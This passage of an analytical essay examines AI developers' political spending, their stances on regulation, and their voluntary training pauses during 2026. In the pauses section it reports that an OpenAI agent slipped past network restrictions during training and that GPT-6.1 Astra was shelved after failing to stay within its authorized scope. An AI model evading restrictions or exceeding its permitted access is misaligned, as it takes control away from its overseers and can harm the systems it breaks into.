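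Brockman is OpenAI's president, but his gift to Leading the Future is weak evidence that a developer with a single line of business fights regulation hard. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in many companies, gave just as much between them. Brockman's gift was also personal, and it went against OpenAI's stated position. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, the Act's author, in a New York congressional primary.

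Bores lost in June, but the winning side lost support. OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million, and Conway later said he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway, so the win rates in the table are a poor measure of influence. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI regulation after the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

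The two networks together spent about $117 million, which is little for companies with so much to lose. Under the invented lobbying formula used earlier, in which spending $10 million gives an even chance of success, a company trying to save $34 billion (the estimated cost to Anthropic if every developer were delayed six months) should spend about $570 million. Perhaps donors thought strict rules were unlikely, or learned from the Bores race that spending more would hurt them. The total also leaves out ordinary lobbying, but the industry was not spending as if its survival were at stake.

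Leading the Future had $30 million left after the elections, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Its rival Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funds, plans to make AI an issue in the 2028 elections and to press for a federal law that leaves states free to regulate AI.

### Calls to slow down, and the pauses

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went further than any of the endorsements. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. He feared that AI agents could take control of the entire internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to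 match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported.

Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces".

On 29 September, Nvidia and all five companies in the first table signed the voluntary White House accord. It commits them to internal controls and to the audits and board reviews, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord doesn't require a slowdown, so Zuckerberg could sign it while doubting the need for one.

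Developers also stopped some of their work that year, and OpenAI stopped the most. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After an agent slipped past network restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

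Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A later training delay, in November, coincided with a jump in its shares.

These pauses left valuable assets idle. GPT-6.1 Astra had cost money to train and was losing value as rivals caught up, though the chips could do other work. The companies therefore do not resist every loss. But they chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, as OpenAI did on 28 August.

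Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion a week, and the company has an 80% chance of fixing the fault in two weeks and a 20% chance of needing twenty. A rule that forbids restarting before the fault is fixed would cost it $5.6 billion on average. If the company could restart after two weeks even with the fault unfixed, it would lose at most $2 billion, plus whatever harm the fault may cause. The difference is largest when the fault is hard to fix and a rival is about to release a better model, which are the cases a regulator would worry about most.

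OpenAI had other reasons to stop. A model that has already broken into other companies' systems can expose its developer to lawsuits, and a second accident might have led Congress to impose much stricter rules. The pauses show that developers will give up some revenue to avoid an accident, but not that they would let someone else decide whether to pause. Anthropic's draft bill suggests that at least one developer would want a judge to decide.

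### How the predictions fare

A developer's financial exposure to AI is a poor predictor of whether it opposes regulation. Anthropic, which has one line of business, has supported rules most consistently, while Meta, which is diversified, has doubted them most consistently. OpenAI has moved from one side to the other without becoming any less dependent on its models. However, most of the rules they disagreed about would cost far less than 1% of a developer's value, and even a company with only one product can afford an audit. The record therefore shows that exposed companies do not resist all regulation, but not whether they would resist a rule that threatened most of what they own.

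The type of rule better explains the developers' positions. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and reached the same governor a year apart. SB 1047, which could have barred a model's release, split the developers and failed. SB 53 required documents and met much less resistance. Some of that difference may be due to Governor Newsom, who had made it clear in 2024 what he would not sign. Meta's refusal to sign the European code is the main exception, because the other developers found its requirements light enough to accept.

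Open weights may explain why Meta is the exception. Meta has released many of its models for anyone to download and modify. It can't switch off the copies or monitor how people use them, so a duty to control a model after release is far more expensive for Meta than for OpenAI or Anthropic. This difference comes from Meta's business model, not from how much of its value lies in AI. The explanation also fits the prediction about competition, since the same duties would give closed developers an advantage. But it explains Meta's opposition to SB 1047 better than its objections to the code, some of which were about legal uncertainty.

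Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI want rules in order to hurt competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to win regulation that would favour it. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House similarly accuse developers of lobbying for rules that raise costs for smaller rivals.

Fixed compliance costs would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year whatever a developer's size, they would take about 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $40 billion and 10% from one with $500 million. Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Lehane likewise wants federal rules to cover only a handful of the richest laboratories, and says they should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI has signed a letter defending such models.

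Exemptions rebut the charge that AI developers support regulation to burden small competitors, but only for start-ups. A company that has just passed the exemption threshold has to pay the full cost of compliance while its revenue is still small, and it is more likely than a start-up to become a serious rival. Even so, a developer that mainly wanted to burden small competitors would be unlikely to campaign to exempt most of them.

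Sincere belief is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's support for regulation. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and the company has backed rules when the federal government was hostile to them and its rivals were campaigning against them. But Anthropic also sells to businesses that want a careful supplier, so it is difficult to tell whether it supports rules out of conviction or to protect its reputation. The two motives would lead to different positions on a rule that was expensive and that customers didn't notice.

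The rules OpenAI expected to face otherwise probably matter more in its case. By September 2026 it faced investigations, a growing number of state laws and voters who were turning against AI. By Election Day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. A moderate federal law passed before December would have been safer for OpenAI than whatever the next Congress might write. Lehane's explanation was that the models had become much more capable. This is compatible with the account here, since more capable models also make strict rules more likely.

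The best test of developers' support for regulation is whether they back bills that would let a regulator keep a model off the market, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July. Even so, they would risk little by supporting such bills while these have little chance of passing, just as European oil companies risked little by asking for a worldwide carbon price in 2015. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate in Washington on 1 December between a Utah lawmaker, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate, none of whom was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.
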